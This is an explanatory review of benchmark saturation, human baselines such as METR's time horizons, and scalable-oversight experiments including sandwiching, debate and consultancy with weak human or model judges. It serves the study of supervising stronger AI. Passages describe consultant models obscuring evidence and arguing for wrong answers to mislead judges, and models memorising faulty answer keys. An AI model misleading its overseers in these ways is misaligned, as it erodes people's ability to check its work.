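Researchers were choosing questions that models got wrong before Phan and colleagues did. The questions in HellaSwag, a 2019 test that asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, were filtered against the best models of the time, yet people got more than 95% of them right. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, name HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam as examples of this practice and warn that it biases comparisons between models and people.

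Humanity's Last Exam uses human reviewers because, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge, models may fail a question that doesn't test advanced knowledge. Reviewers gave low marks to questions that were hard only because they involved large calculations and the models had no calculator. But the reviewers' instructions also said that a question below graduate level could be acceptable if the models got it wrong, so a question's inclusion in the exam doesn't guarantee that people will find it hard.

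The best model scored about 13% when the exam came out, and Texas A&M reports scores of around 40% to 50% for leading models about a year later, although the questions had not become any easier for people.

### Difficulty measured in working time

METR measures difficulty by the time a skilled person needs, so very different tasks can be compared on one scale. For a programming task, METR's *Bounty*, an early public call for tasks, uses the time needed by a decent engineer who knows the language but has never seen the code. Contributors had to find someone other than the author to try the task, log progress every half hour and stop the clock for breaks. METR offered to pay three times the cost of having a person complete the task, partly because checking for bugs and loopholes takes so much work.

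For the first version of METR's chart, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. The shortest took seconds, such as recognising which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster. Professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of the successful times, so two successes of four and nine hours give a task length of six. They then fitted the equation

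p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that a model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ converts any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so a model has an even chance of completing a task of length h. This length is the model's 50% time horizon.

How long a task takes depends heavily on the person. On problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted.

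Many figures for how long people take are also rough. Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed METR's data, report that each task in the 228-task suite METR used in early 2026 typically had about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, too few people succeeded or the measurement was unusable for some other reason, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. The original suite used estimates for 21 of its 169 tasks, about 12%.

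Leaving out failed attempts also matters, because the people who succeed are likely to be faster. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failures raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But their doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's times are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how hard a given task is for a given person.

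Even an accurate estimate of how long people take to do a task doesn't measure how hard the task is to check. Researchers who use such tasks to study supervision therefore need a separate baseline for how often people judge finished attempts correctly in the time they have.

### The cost of longer tasks

METR can place a model on its scale only if the suite contains tasks that the model usually fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) released an enlarged suite and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. Within weeks, the suite had almost too few hard tasks to measure a new model. Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February, solved some of the hardest tasks, which took people only about 30 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. A METR researcher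 told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but people have to do them before researchers can add them. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays at least $50 an hour. Many programmers would have to leave their jobs to make time for it.

Two baselines for each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of expert work, even if every attempt succeeded. In Kwa and colleagues' study, only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. At that rate, and if failed attempts last as long as successful ones, researchers would need about 6,200 hours. METR assumed in its call for tasks that a suitable engineer earns $100 to $200 an hour, so the work would cost roughly $620,000 to $1.25 million. Models also improve during the work. They appear to have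 partly saturated MirrorCode, a suite of long tasks developed by METR and Epoch AI, before it was finished.

METR added much longer tasks in its update of 20 November 2026. Newsroom America describes their human times as "estimated", which suggests that METR now relies more on expert guesses and less on timed attempts. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR also added open-ended tasks, where it compares the quality of the work as well as its length. In one, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

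*BRIDGE* (2026) examines whether researchers could avoid new human studies by predicting people's completion times from models' results. This would be much cheaper, but it works only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. But Nguyen and Fithian analyzed METR's data and found that, among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for models. In that range, a model's results are therefore almost useless for predicting how long a person would need.

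## Do standard language and multimodal datasets remain hard?

Most datasets that researchers have used to test supervision are now easy for leading AI models, though they are as hard for unaided people as when they first appeared. In 2022, the best model Bowman and colleagues used answered about two-thirds of MMLU questions correctly, whereas today's models rarely miss a question when the answer key is correct.

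### Text datasets from release to late 2026

GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU when the benchmark came out in 2020. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, close to the estimate for experts, and Lee notes that AI companies have stopped reporting their MMLU scores. MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options per question, is also becoming easy for leading models. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 92.4% for that model, the best of 138.

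GPT-4 scored 38.8% on GPQA Diamond in 2023, less than half the experts' 81%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, reports 96.0% for it and 92.6% to 95.3% for five other recent models. That month Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, dropped GPQA Diamond from its combined index because models had saturated it. Anthropic had already called the dataset saturated when its own model reached 94%, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 capabilities*.

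Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists GPQA Diamond baselines of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, but Rein and colleagues measured those scores on the whole GPQA collection rather than the Diamond subset. Leading models score far above experts whether the baseline comes from the full collection or from Diamond.

MATH is a dataset of competition mathematics problems. When it appeared in 2021, GPT-2 solved 6.9% of them. Among the few people its creators tested, a computer science PhD student scored about 40% and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%. OpenAI's o3 has since scored 99.2% on MATH-500, a widely used subset.

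Current scores on QuALITY are harder to find. People who could read the whole passage scored 93.5%, and the best model scored 55.4% when the dataset was released in 2021. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind included QuALITY in the score tables they published in autumn 2026. Both companies now report tests on far longer texts. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of finding particular items in 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, while a typical QuALITY passage has about 5,000. Finding an item takes less understanding than answering a question about a story, but it would be surprising if current models were still well below people on QuALITY.

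Humanity's Last Exam has stayed hard for longer. The best model at its release in early 2025, o3-mini, scored 13.4%. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had reached 59.0%, or 64.5% with tools, according to developers' figures collected by R&D World (2026). The best score in independent runs by Artificial Analysis was 55.5%. Many testers are now moving to HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Google DeepMind reports scores on it of 71.3% for Gemini 4 Neon, 67.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 64.0% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Nobody has measured how well people do on either version. Specialists can presumably answer questions in their own field, but no individual could answer most of the exam.

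Results are more mixed on multimodal tests, which combine text with images or video. MMMU has university-level questions about images, and Flat-Pack Bench has questions about videos of people assembling furniture.

| Dataset | Human baseline | Best model at release | Best recent score | Do models still fall below experts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | About 90% (estimate for experts) | 43.9% (GPT-3) | 88–93% (leading models since 2024) | No, about level |
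| QuALITY | 93.5% | 55.4% | Missing from recent company tables | Probably not |
| GPQA Diamond | 81% experts, 22% non-experts | 38.8% (GPT-4) | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra) | No |
| MATH | 40% PhD student, 90% olympiad medallist | 6.9% (GPT-2) | 99.2% on MATH-500 (o3) | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Not measured | 13.4% (o3-mini) | 59.0% without tools (Claude Mythos 5) | Unknown |
| MMMU | 76–89% (students of the subject) | 56% (GPT-4V) | 84% in 2025 (GPT-5) | No, within their range |
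| Flat-Pack Bench | Above 94% | About 41% | No later score found | Yes, in spring 2026 |

### Why scores near the ceiling cannot rank models

A score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 94% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.94 × 0.06 / 198), or about 1.7 points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is √2 times as large, about 2.4 points, so two models must differ by nearly five points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The six models in OpenAI's table are within 3.4 points of one another, a difference of about seven questions. Distinguishing a 94% model from a 95% model would require about 4,000 questions, and Rein and colleagues collected only 546.

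Researchers can distinguish a real difference from chance somewhat better by comparing models question by question. If the better of two models solved everything the other did and seven more questions, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But companies usually publish only the totals, so researchers can't make this comparison.

Wrong answer keys lower the ceiling itself. Suppose a share e of the official answers is wrong, a model answers a share a of the sound questions correctly, and it gives the official answer to a share m of the faulty ones. Its score is then

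(1 − e) × a + e × m

Lee estimates that about 6.5% of MMLU questions are faulty. A model that made no mistakes and never matched a wrong answer key would therefore score about 93.5%. GPT-4.1's score of 90.2% would mean that it answered about 96% of the sound questions correctly. A model can score above 93.5% if it has memorised the wrong answers, so the highest scores on a flawed test may be a sign of contamination.

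The ceiling on Humanity's Last Exam could be lower still. If every public answer that experts disputed in Phan and colleagues' audit were wrong, a perfect model would score about 85%, and Mythos 5's 59% would mean it had solved about 70% of the questions with correct answer keys. GPQA Diamond appears to have a smaller share of wrong answers. A model has scored 96% on it, which would be unlikely if many more than eight of the 198 official answers were wrong, unless the model had learned the errors.

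Some scores also depend on which questions a company allows its model to answer. Claude Fable 5 refuses some biology and chemistry questions as a precaution against misuse. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, answered the questions Fable 5 refused, but 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. Researchers who planned a supervision experiment around the higher score might find that the model refuses many of the questions.

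### How common is saturation?

Researchers have had no agreed way to measure saturation, so they often judge it by impression. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score that seems attainable. If the scores are close together but still far below that level, the benchmark is stagnant, and better models may spread the scores out again. The definition does not refer to human performance, so a benchmark can remain unsaturated after models surpass people, provided the models still differ measurably from one another.

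Akhtar and colleagues turn the definition into an index that compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in their scores. Writing those scores as s₁ and s₅, they calculate

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

The index S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of at least 0.7 high and at least 0.9 very high. On MATH-500, for example, the top five scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2%, which gave an R of about 0.30 and an index of 0.92. The same calculation for the five best GPQA Diamond scores in OpenAI's September table, which run from 93.7% to 96.0%, gives an index of 0.93.

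The formula divides by √n, whereas the usual standard error would divide by n. This keeps very large benchmarks from dominating the analysis, but it treats 500 questions as if they were 22. Dividing by n would lower the index for MATH-500 from 0.92 to 0.14, even though the top models would still be too close to tell apart with 95% confidence. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change across their sample, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same (correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% kept the same category. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one has saturated.

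The index also leaves out the second condition in the definition. LiveBench, which its creators update regularly, had an index of 0.99 although the best models scored only about 79% on it. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation, but a reader who saw only the index could think that models had solved LiveBench.

To find benchmarks in active use, the researchers went through 61 reports from large AI developers and added widely cited papers. They kept only text benchmarks with clear scoring and up-to-date results, then added some to fill gaps, for a total of 60. A team of 23 annotators recorded details such as each benchmark's age, size, language and answer format, and the researchers examined how 14 properties related to saturation. The index was high or very high for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and very high for 14 of those 29.

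Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This difference was not statistically significant by itself, but age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects in a model that included the other properties. Benchmarks with more questions had lower indices, partly because adding questions reduces the uncertainty, which lowers the index for the same gap in scores.

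Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. The comparison is suggestive at best, because benchmarks written by crowd workers tend to be older, and expert writing may only delay saturation. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as one that had not saturated despite years of exposure. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting scores of 97.5% to 98.5% for five models on the first version of ARC-AGI.

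The study found that keeping test questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of its 60 benchmarks were private, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Artificial Analysis has nevertheless doubled the weight of private tests in its index, to 40%, to make it harder for companies to tune their models to the questions. This need not contradict the study, because a private test may prevent cheating and still become too easy as models improve. The study also found no reliable benefit from open-ended answers or more varied wording. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable, but they were on average 16 months younger than English-only ones.

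### Saturated for models, hard for people

Supervision researchers can still use a saturated dataset, because its questions have not become easier for the people who will judge the answers. Models that score 96% on GPQA Diamond can also give non-experts much more help than models could when the dataset appeared.

The new difficulty is that the model is too reliable for the dataset to show whether oversight helps. If supervisors would otherwise copy a model that is right 96% of the time, an oversight method that caught half of its mistakes would raise accuracy by only two percentage points, which is too little to detect with 198 questions.

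Researchers can no longer treat a strong model's ordinary answers to MMLU, MATH or GPQA as work that needs much supervision, but there are ways around this. They can use an older model that makes more mistakes, although the result may not hold for newer models, whose mistakes may be harder to spot. They can also keep GPQA demanding by having a strong model defend wrong answers as well as right ones.

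The best model still gets more than a quarter of HLE-Diamond's questions wrong, and most of the questions are probably far too hard for people outside the relevant field. With 1,000 questions, chance alone would also be unlikely to produce the 7.3-point gap between Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Sol. The dataset's main drawback for supervision is that it has no human baseline, so researchers would have to measure one themselves.

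### Multimodal tests of expert knowledge

MMMU, released in 2023, covers 30 university subjects. Each question comes with at least one image, such as a medical scan, a circuit diagram or a page of sheet music. For the human baseline, 90 final-year students answered questions in their own subjects. They could use textbooks but not the web, and they scored between 76% and 89%. GPT-4V scored about 56% at the time, and GPT-5 reached 84% in 2025.

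Some of MMMU's questions can be answered without looking at the picture. Its successor, MMMU-Pro, removes such questions and increases the answer options from four to ten, which lowers the expected score from random guessing from 25% to 10%. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest MMMU-Pro score of any model in summer 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 1,730 questions for the test, which is enough to distinguish strong models about three points apart.

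For supervision, the most useful questions in these sets are those whose images take training to interpret. Most people can see a scan without knowing what it shows, so a model could help them. But MMMU's human baseline comes from students of each subject, so researchers would need to test people from outside the subject to learn how much they need the model. HLE-Diamond contains another 272 questions with images, again without human scores.

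### Spatial tasks that people find easy

Models' clearest remaining weaknesses are on visual tasks that require no specialist knowledge. *Flat-Pack Bench* (2026) uses videos of people assembling IKEA furniture. Its questions cover which labelled part comes next, in what order several parts were attached, and which part in one image matches a part in another. 101.5 The Fox's *AI Is Worse Than Humans At Putting Furniture Together* reports that people answered more than 94% correctly, while the best of about two dozen AI systems, including GPT-5 and Gemini, got about 41% right. The models received one frame per second of video, so they may have missed some detail, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points.

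Staff at Epoch AI devised a similar test at a company retreat. They laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual, and asked them to identify the step in which each part is first used. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that the best models scored around 40%. Informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. The result agrees with the larger study but is anecdotal, because the test used one piece of furniture and had no proper human baseline.

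Both results date from spring 2026, and there appears to be no published rerun of either test with newer models. Models have improved rapidly on other visual tests. In OpenAI's table, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 and GPT-6 Astra 0.84 for accuracy in transcribing string quartets from sheet music. The score on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether models can locate items on a computer screen, rose from 76.9% to 92.7%. Google DeepMind reports 89.0% for Gemini 4 Neon on questions about long videos. Floor plans seem to be harder. The best similarity score on Blueprint-Bench 2 is 58.6%, for Gemini 4 Carbon. None of these tables includes human scores, so they show that models are improving but not whether they have caught up with humans.

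ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a gap of this kind can close. It is a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover, and human testing confirmed that people could solve every one. R&D World reports that the leading models all scored below 1% at its launch, including Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out in February 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% using OpenAI software that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves. It also needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed. Because scores can change this much in seven months or less, a furniture score from May is weak evidence about models in December.

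Tasks that are easy for people and hard for models are unsuitable for supervision research, because someone who can answer 94% of the furniture questions correctly has little to gain from a model that answers 41%. A benchmark that models have not saturated is therefore suitable for testing supervision only if people also find the task hard.

### Giving up one of four features

Epoch AI argues in an article that it no longer works to build reasoning benchmarks the familiar way, with tests that use only text, take a human expert at most several hours, are easy to grade, and contain tasks that human experts do better than models. It recommends giving up at least one of these features, and keeping the others where possible, in order to continue measuring what models can do. Testing supervision is a different aim, for which giving up some of these features is more useful than giving up others.

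Adding images is the easiest change, and Epoch AI notes that one person can still build an interesting multimodal test in about a week. But its example, the furniture test, is easy for people. Images help a supervision researcher only if interpreting them takes expertise that the supervisor lacks.

Longer tasks are more promising because supervisors may not have time to inspect all the work, even when they understand each part. Epoch AI suggests long software projects, such as writing a C compiler that matches the widely used ones, and long series of card games like Magic: The Gathering, in which a player should improve with experience. The compiler is a better test of supervision than the card games, where a supervisor only has to check who won. The compiler's code would be far too long to review in an afternoon, but researchers could find its faults by running a large set of programs through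 it.

But length alone may not keep a test hard for models. GraphWalks fills a model's context with a network of connections that the model must trace. Earlier models had scored below 40% on it before Claude Mythos reached 80%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has since scored 96.2%.

The third option is to accept work that is hard to grade. This comes closest to the situations where people will need help with supervision, but it can leave an experiment without ground truth. Epoch AI proposes borrowing the procedures that professions already use to judge their members' work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria they used for human contestants. A supervision experiment could ask students to judge the proofs and use the official marks as the answer key. Epoch AI also mentions law reviews, short-story contests and best-paper awards.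 These would be weaker sources of ground truth because the judges may disagree or reward work that merely impresses them.

The last option is to set tasks beyond the ability of human experts. Epoch AI's examples include open mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check, and optimisation problems, such as making numerical software run faster, where a model can keep improving after it passes the best human result. But if a program can grade the work in seconds, supervisors could run it and would have nothing left to judge. Researchers would have to ask supervisors to assess the work without access to the program.

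Longer tasks and tasks beyond human experts are the most useful for testing supervision, provided that the researchers have a reliable check that the supervisors lack. Work that is hard to grade is suitable when a trusted panel can score it. Adding images helps least, since images make a task hard to supervise only when it also demands expertise. Epoch AI warns that all four kinds of test take more time and money to build than older tests. Supervision researchers also have the expense of measuring how well people judge the work without help.

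## Can a solvable task be made hard by limiting the judge?

Researchers can make a task hard for supervisors even if most people could do it. Anyone who reads a short story carefully can answer questions about it, but few people can do so in five minutes. The answer key remains reliable because it comes from people who had no time limit. Whether the results apply to a model more capable than any person depends on how closely the artificial limit resembles a real one.

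### The steps of a sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues describe the full design as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts prompt, question or train the model until they are convinced it does the task well. Experts then compare that model with one they have trained themselves. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight method and run the inner loop again. Finally, they judge whether methods of that type are good enough and, if not, how often they fail and how much harm the failures could do. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt.

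Most experiments simplify this design. Bowman and colleagues let participants talk to a model but not retrain it, and used existing answer keys instead of expert reviewers. Researchers also must choose whether the supervisors (called "judges" in debate research) will lack expertise, time or information.

### People working with a chat assistant

Bowman and colleagues made MMLU hard by using participants who lacked expertise, and QuALITY hard by limiting their time. A typical QuALITY story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question. They earned at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful. Participants could ask it anything and could reset the conversation to see whether it would repeat a claim.

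| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY with a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of people with the model, weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The participants' scores exclude the strongest person in each group. On both datasets, people with the model did better than people or the model alone, but they used it differently on each. For QuALITY, they asked the model for a quotation containing the answer and then looked for it in the story. For MMLU, they couldn't look up facts, so they tested the model's consistency, for example by asking whether each option was true and resetting the conversation in between.

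Participants also became overconfident. On MMLU their average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, more than their accuracy did. When the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on only 81% of MMLU questions and 88% of QuALITY questions.

*Confirmation bias* offers a less encouraging explanation of the MMLU result. Its reanalysis of the data found that participants were less likely to be right when a conversation went beyond one turn. They may simply have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. Suppose a person knows a share k of the answers and otherwise guesses among four options. An unaided score of 57.2% then means that

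k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.572

so k is about 0.43. If the person copies the model on the other 57% of questions, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, the combined score is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. The participants scored 75.4%. For QuALITY the same calculation gives 72%, a little below their actual 76.8%, which leaves some room for a benefit from checking quotations.

The transcripts can't show whether copying explains most of the gain, because people may also have talked longer about harder questions. If it does, the gain will shrink as models acquire all of their supervisors' knowledge.

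### Consulting a model that is usually right

The two studies in *Confirmation bias* used two-option questions on medicine, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, a constructed language. Few participants could answer the questions. The researchers chose them so that the model's own answer was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that the model was usually right.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions. They gave an initial answer, questioned GPT-3.5 as they liked, and could then change their answer. Half of them also read two AI-written arguments, one for each option, before the conversation. Accuracy across both groups rose from about 55% to 71%, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's own answer. Those who read the arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the two groups did not differ significantly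 in how much they improved. The arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong.

The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to look into. This group scored 73% and the other 74%. Ten more people researched the same questions without AI help and also averaged 73%. Two of them beat all 106 participants in the main study.

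Online research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of those who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The freelancers may have taken support for one claim as support for the whole answer.

The extra assistance may have been poor, since experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested research questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The studies are therefore weak evidence about more elaborate methods, such as a full debate. They do show that an oversight method should have to do better than accepting every answer a good model gives.

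### Debates about a hidden passage

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared different ways of limiting the judge in one experiment. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides of each question, and four models of varying strength acted as judges. The researchers drew 128 questions from each of nine datasets.

For three datasets, including QuALITY, the debaters could read and quote from a passage that the judge could not see, and a tool confirmed that each quotation was genuine. Five datasets, including MMLU and GPQA, had closed questions, for which the judge and the debaters had the same information. The last dataset was MMMU, where the judge and the debaters could all see the images.

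Debate always produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy, where the judge consults a model that defends a randomly assigned answer. But whether debate was better than letting the judge answer alone depended on the type of task.

| Task | Judge | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden passage | Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better |
| Hidden passage | GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and 1.5 | Better |
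| Closed questions | Gemma 7B | Worse |
| Closed questions | GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Closed questions | Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference |
| Closed questions | Gemini Pro 1.5 | Worse |
| MMMU | Gemini Pro 1.5 | No significant difference |

The MMMU result provides little evidence about weak supervisors, because the only one of the four judges that could process images was Gemini Pro 1.5, which judged debates between copies of itself.

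### Missing information and missing skill

When Kenton and colleagues gave the judges the passage, every judge did better than after a debate. The judges could already read well enough to answer many of the questions but lacked the text, and debate gave them part of it. A judge who lacks skill gains less from the text and still has to choose between two arguments that may both look sound.

Hiding passages from the judge also gives the honest debater an unusual advantage, because even a weak judge can trust a verified quotation. With a closed question, the judge has to assess the debaters' claims directly. Consultants can exploit the judge's lack of information too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when people judged consultancies in an earlier experiment, they made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A judge who had that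 evidence could have avoided such errors by reading it.

An experiment with a hidden passage therefore mainly tests whether a method can get facts from a strong model to a weak judge. A judge with limited time mostly needs help finding the answer if it is in one paragraph, but also needs help understanding the story if the answer depends on all of it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps when no information is hidden from the judge. One model solved a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, a second copy of it acted as a critic by agreeing or disagreeing with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The study scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs of models,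 compared with a consultancy in which the solver only defended its own work, and had no measurable effect for two other pairs.

The gap in problem-solving ability between critic and judge did not predict whether the critic would help. In one pair, the critic, Qwen3.5-122B, solved 74% of the programming problems and the judge solved 65%, and the critic helped. In another pair the gap was wider, 65% to 52%, but the critic did not help. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish this as a general rule.

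### Newer experiments with human judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o argued from scientific sources supplied by the researchers, so the judges lacked both information and expertise. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

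In the largest recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 participants each judged a single case. The study used ten scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

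Accuracy may have improved after debate partly because it started so low, at 41%. With two possible answers, a debate that merely confused the judges would also have raised their accuracy to about 50%. The reported percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, which is too few to show that the final score of 57.6% is better than guessing. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when several judges voted, with votes weighted by confidence. Letting people discuss a debate after judging it did not improve accuracy further.

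Several experiments suggest that hearing both sides helps most when the model is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters relied too heavily on an assistant that showed its verdict, evidence and reasoning. When the assistant was wrong, they did worse than raters without help. Showing raters two opposing verdicts seemed to reduce the problem. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern in cases where the model was arguing for the answer it preferred. With an opponent present, judges were much better at noticing when this answer was wrong, but somewhat worse at accepting it when it was right.

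The overall effect therefore depends on how often the model is right. Suppose it is right on a share a of the questions, and that adding an opponent raises the judge's accuracy by g when the model is wrong and lowers it by l when the model is right. The net gain is

(1 − a) × g − a × l

If g is 20 points and l is 5, the net gain is 7.5 points when researchers assign the model the right answer half the time. When the model chooses its own answer and is right 84% of the time, as Gemini Pro 1.5 was on closed questions, the net loss is 1 point. This may explain why debate regularly beats consultancy when researchers assign the answers, while *Confirmation bias* found no published experiment in which an oversight method helped human judges more than consulting a modern model that chose its own answer.

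### Weaker models in place of people

Experiments with people usually take several weeks to set up, and a participant can spend tens of minutes on each question. Bowman has therefore proposed artificial sandwiching, in which a weaker model replaces the non-experts. Researchers can then try a new idea in a few hours. For example, a small model could judge debates between larger ones, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, or a model that can read only short texts could question one that has read a long document.

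The weaker model must be unable to do the task alone but capable enough to make a real attempt at the human role. Bowman also requires the two models to differ in their aims as well as their abilities. If the stronger model is always trying to help, the weaker one should ask it for the answer, and the experiment involves no oversight. Debate meets this condition because one side has to argue for a wrong answer. For other methods, researchers may have to create the conflict themselves. One commenter suggested a chess program that recommends bad moves at a known rate, so that researchers could control how unreliable its advice was.

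Another commenter thought debate left out conveying what the person wants, which is an important part of sandwiching. The website experiment by Zhou and colleagues included this part. The simulated user had a full list of requirements, and the model had to discover them by asking questions.

Bowman sees artificial sandwiching as a way to try out methods before testing them with people. Carro and colleagues give a reason to keep the human tests, because their debates affected people and models differently. Without debate, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 85% of the questions correctly, compared with 41% for people, so the task did not meet Bowman's first condition. With debate, Claude's score fell to 79%, though chance could explain the drop, and GPT-5.2's rose from 85% to 90%. When the researchers told Claude to start from a false belief in half the cases, it scored 52% without debate and 51% with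 it. But a model told to believe something false may not react to evidence as a person with little knowledge would.

In the COVID-19 experiment, model judges reached the right verdict 69.8% of the time after GPT-4o debates, compared with 70.1% for human judges. When Rahman and colleagues gave the models personas that imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs, the models' accuracy rose to 78.5%, further from the human figure. Even the close match without personas doesn't show that models and people make the same mistakes.

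### Scoring the advantage of telling the truth

Judge accuracy is also an imperfect measure of an oversight method because it depends on how truthful the model already is. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge who believes whatever a model chooses to argue. Current models usually argue for the right answer when they have a choice, so this judge would be highly accurate while providing no oversight.

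Their alternative, the agent score difference (ASD), measures how much more convincing a model is when it argues for the truth. Researchers apply the oversight method twice to each question, with the model arguing for the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. They then calculate

ASD = log p_true − log p_false

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the model has argued for that. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is log(0.8 / 0.6), or about 0.29. For a judge who believes everything, both are 1 and the ASD is 0.

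Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran a small test in which GPT-4o mini judged arguments about 100 school mathematics problems. They used a squared-error version of the score, which simplifies to 2 × (p_true − p_false) and has a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, compared with 1.24 when the judge saw no arguments. Consultancy scored only 0.28 to 0.37, much less than the 1.23 when the judge read a single argument without asking questions, so being able to ask questions seems to have made this judge easier to mislead.

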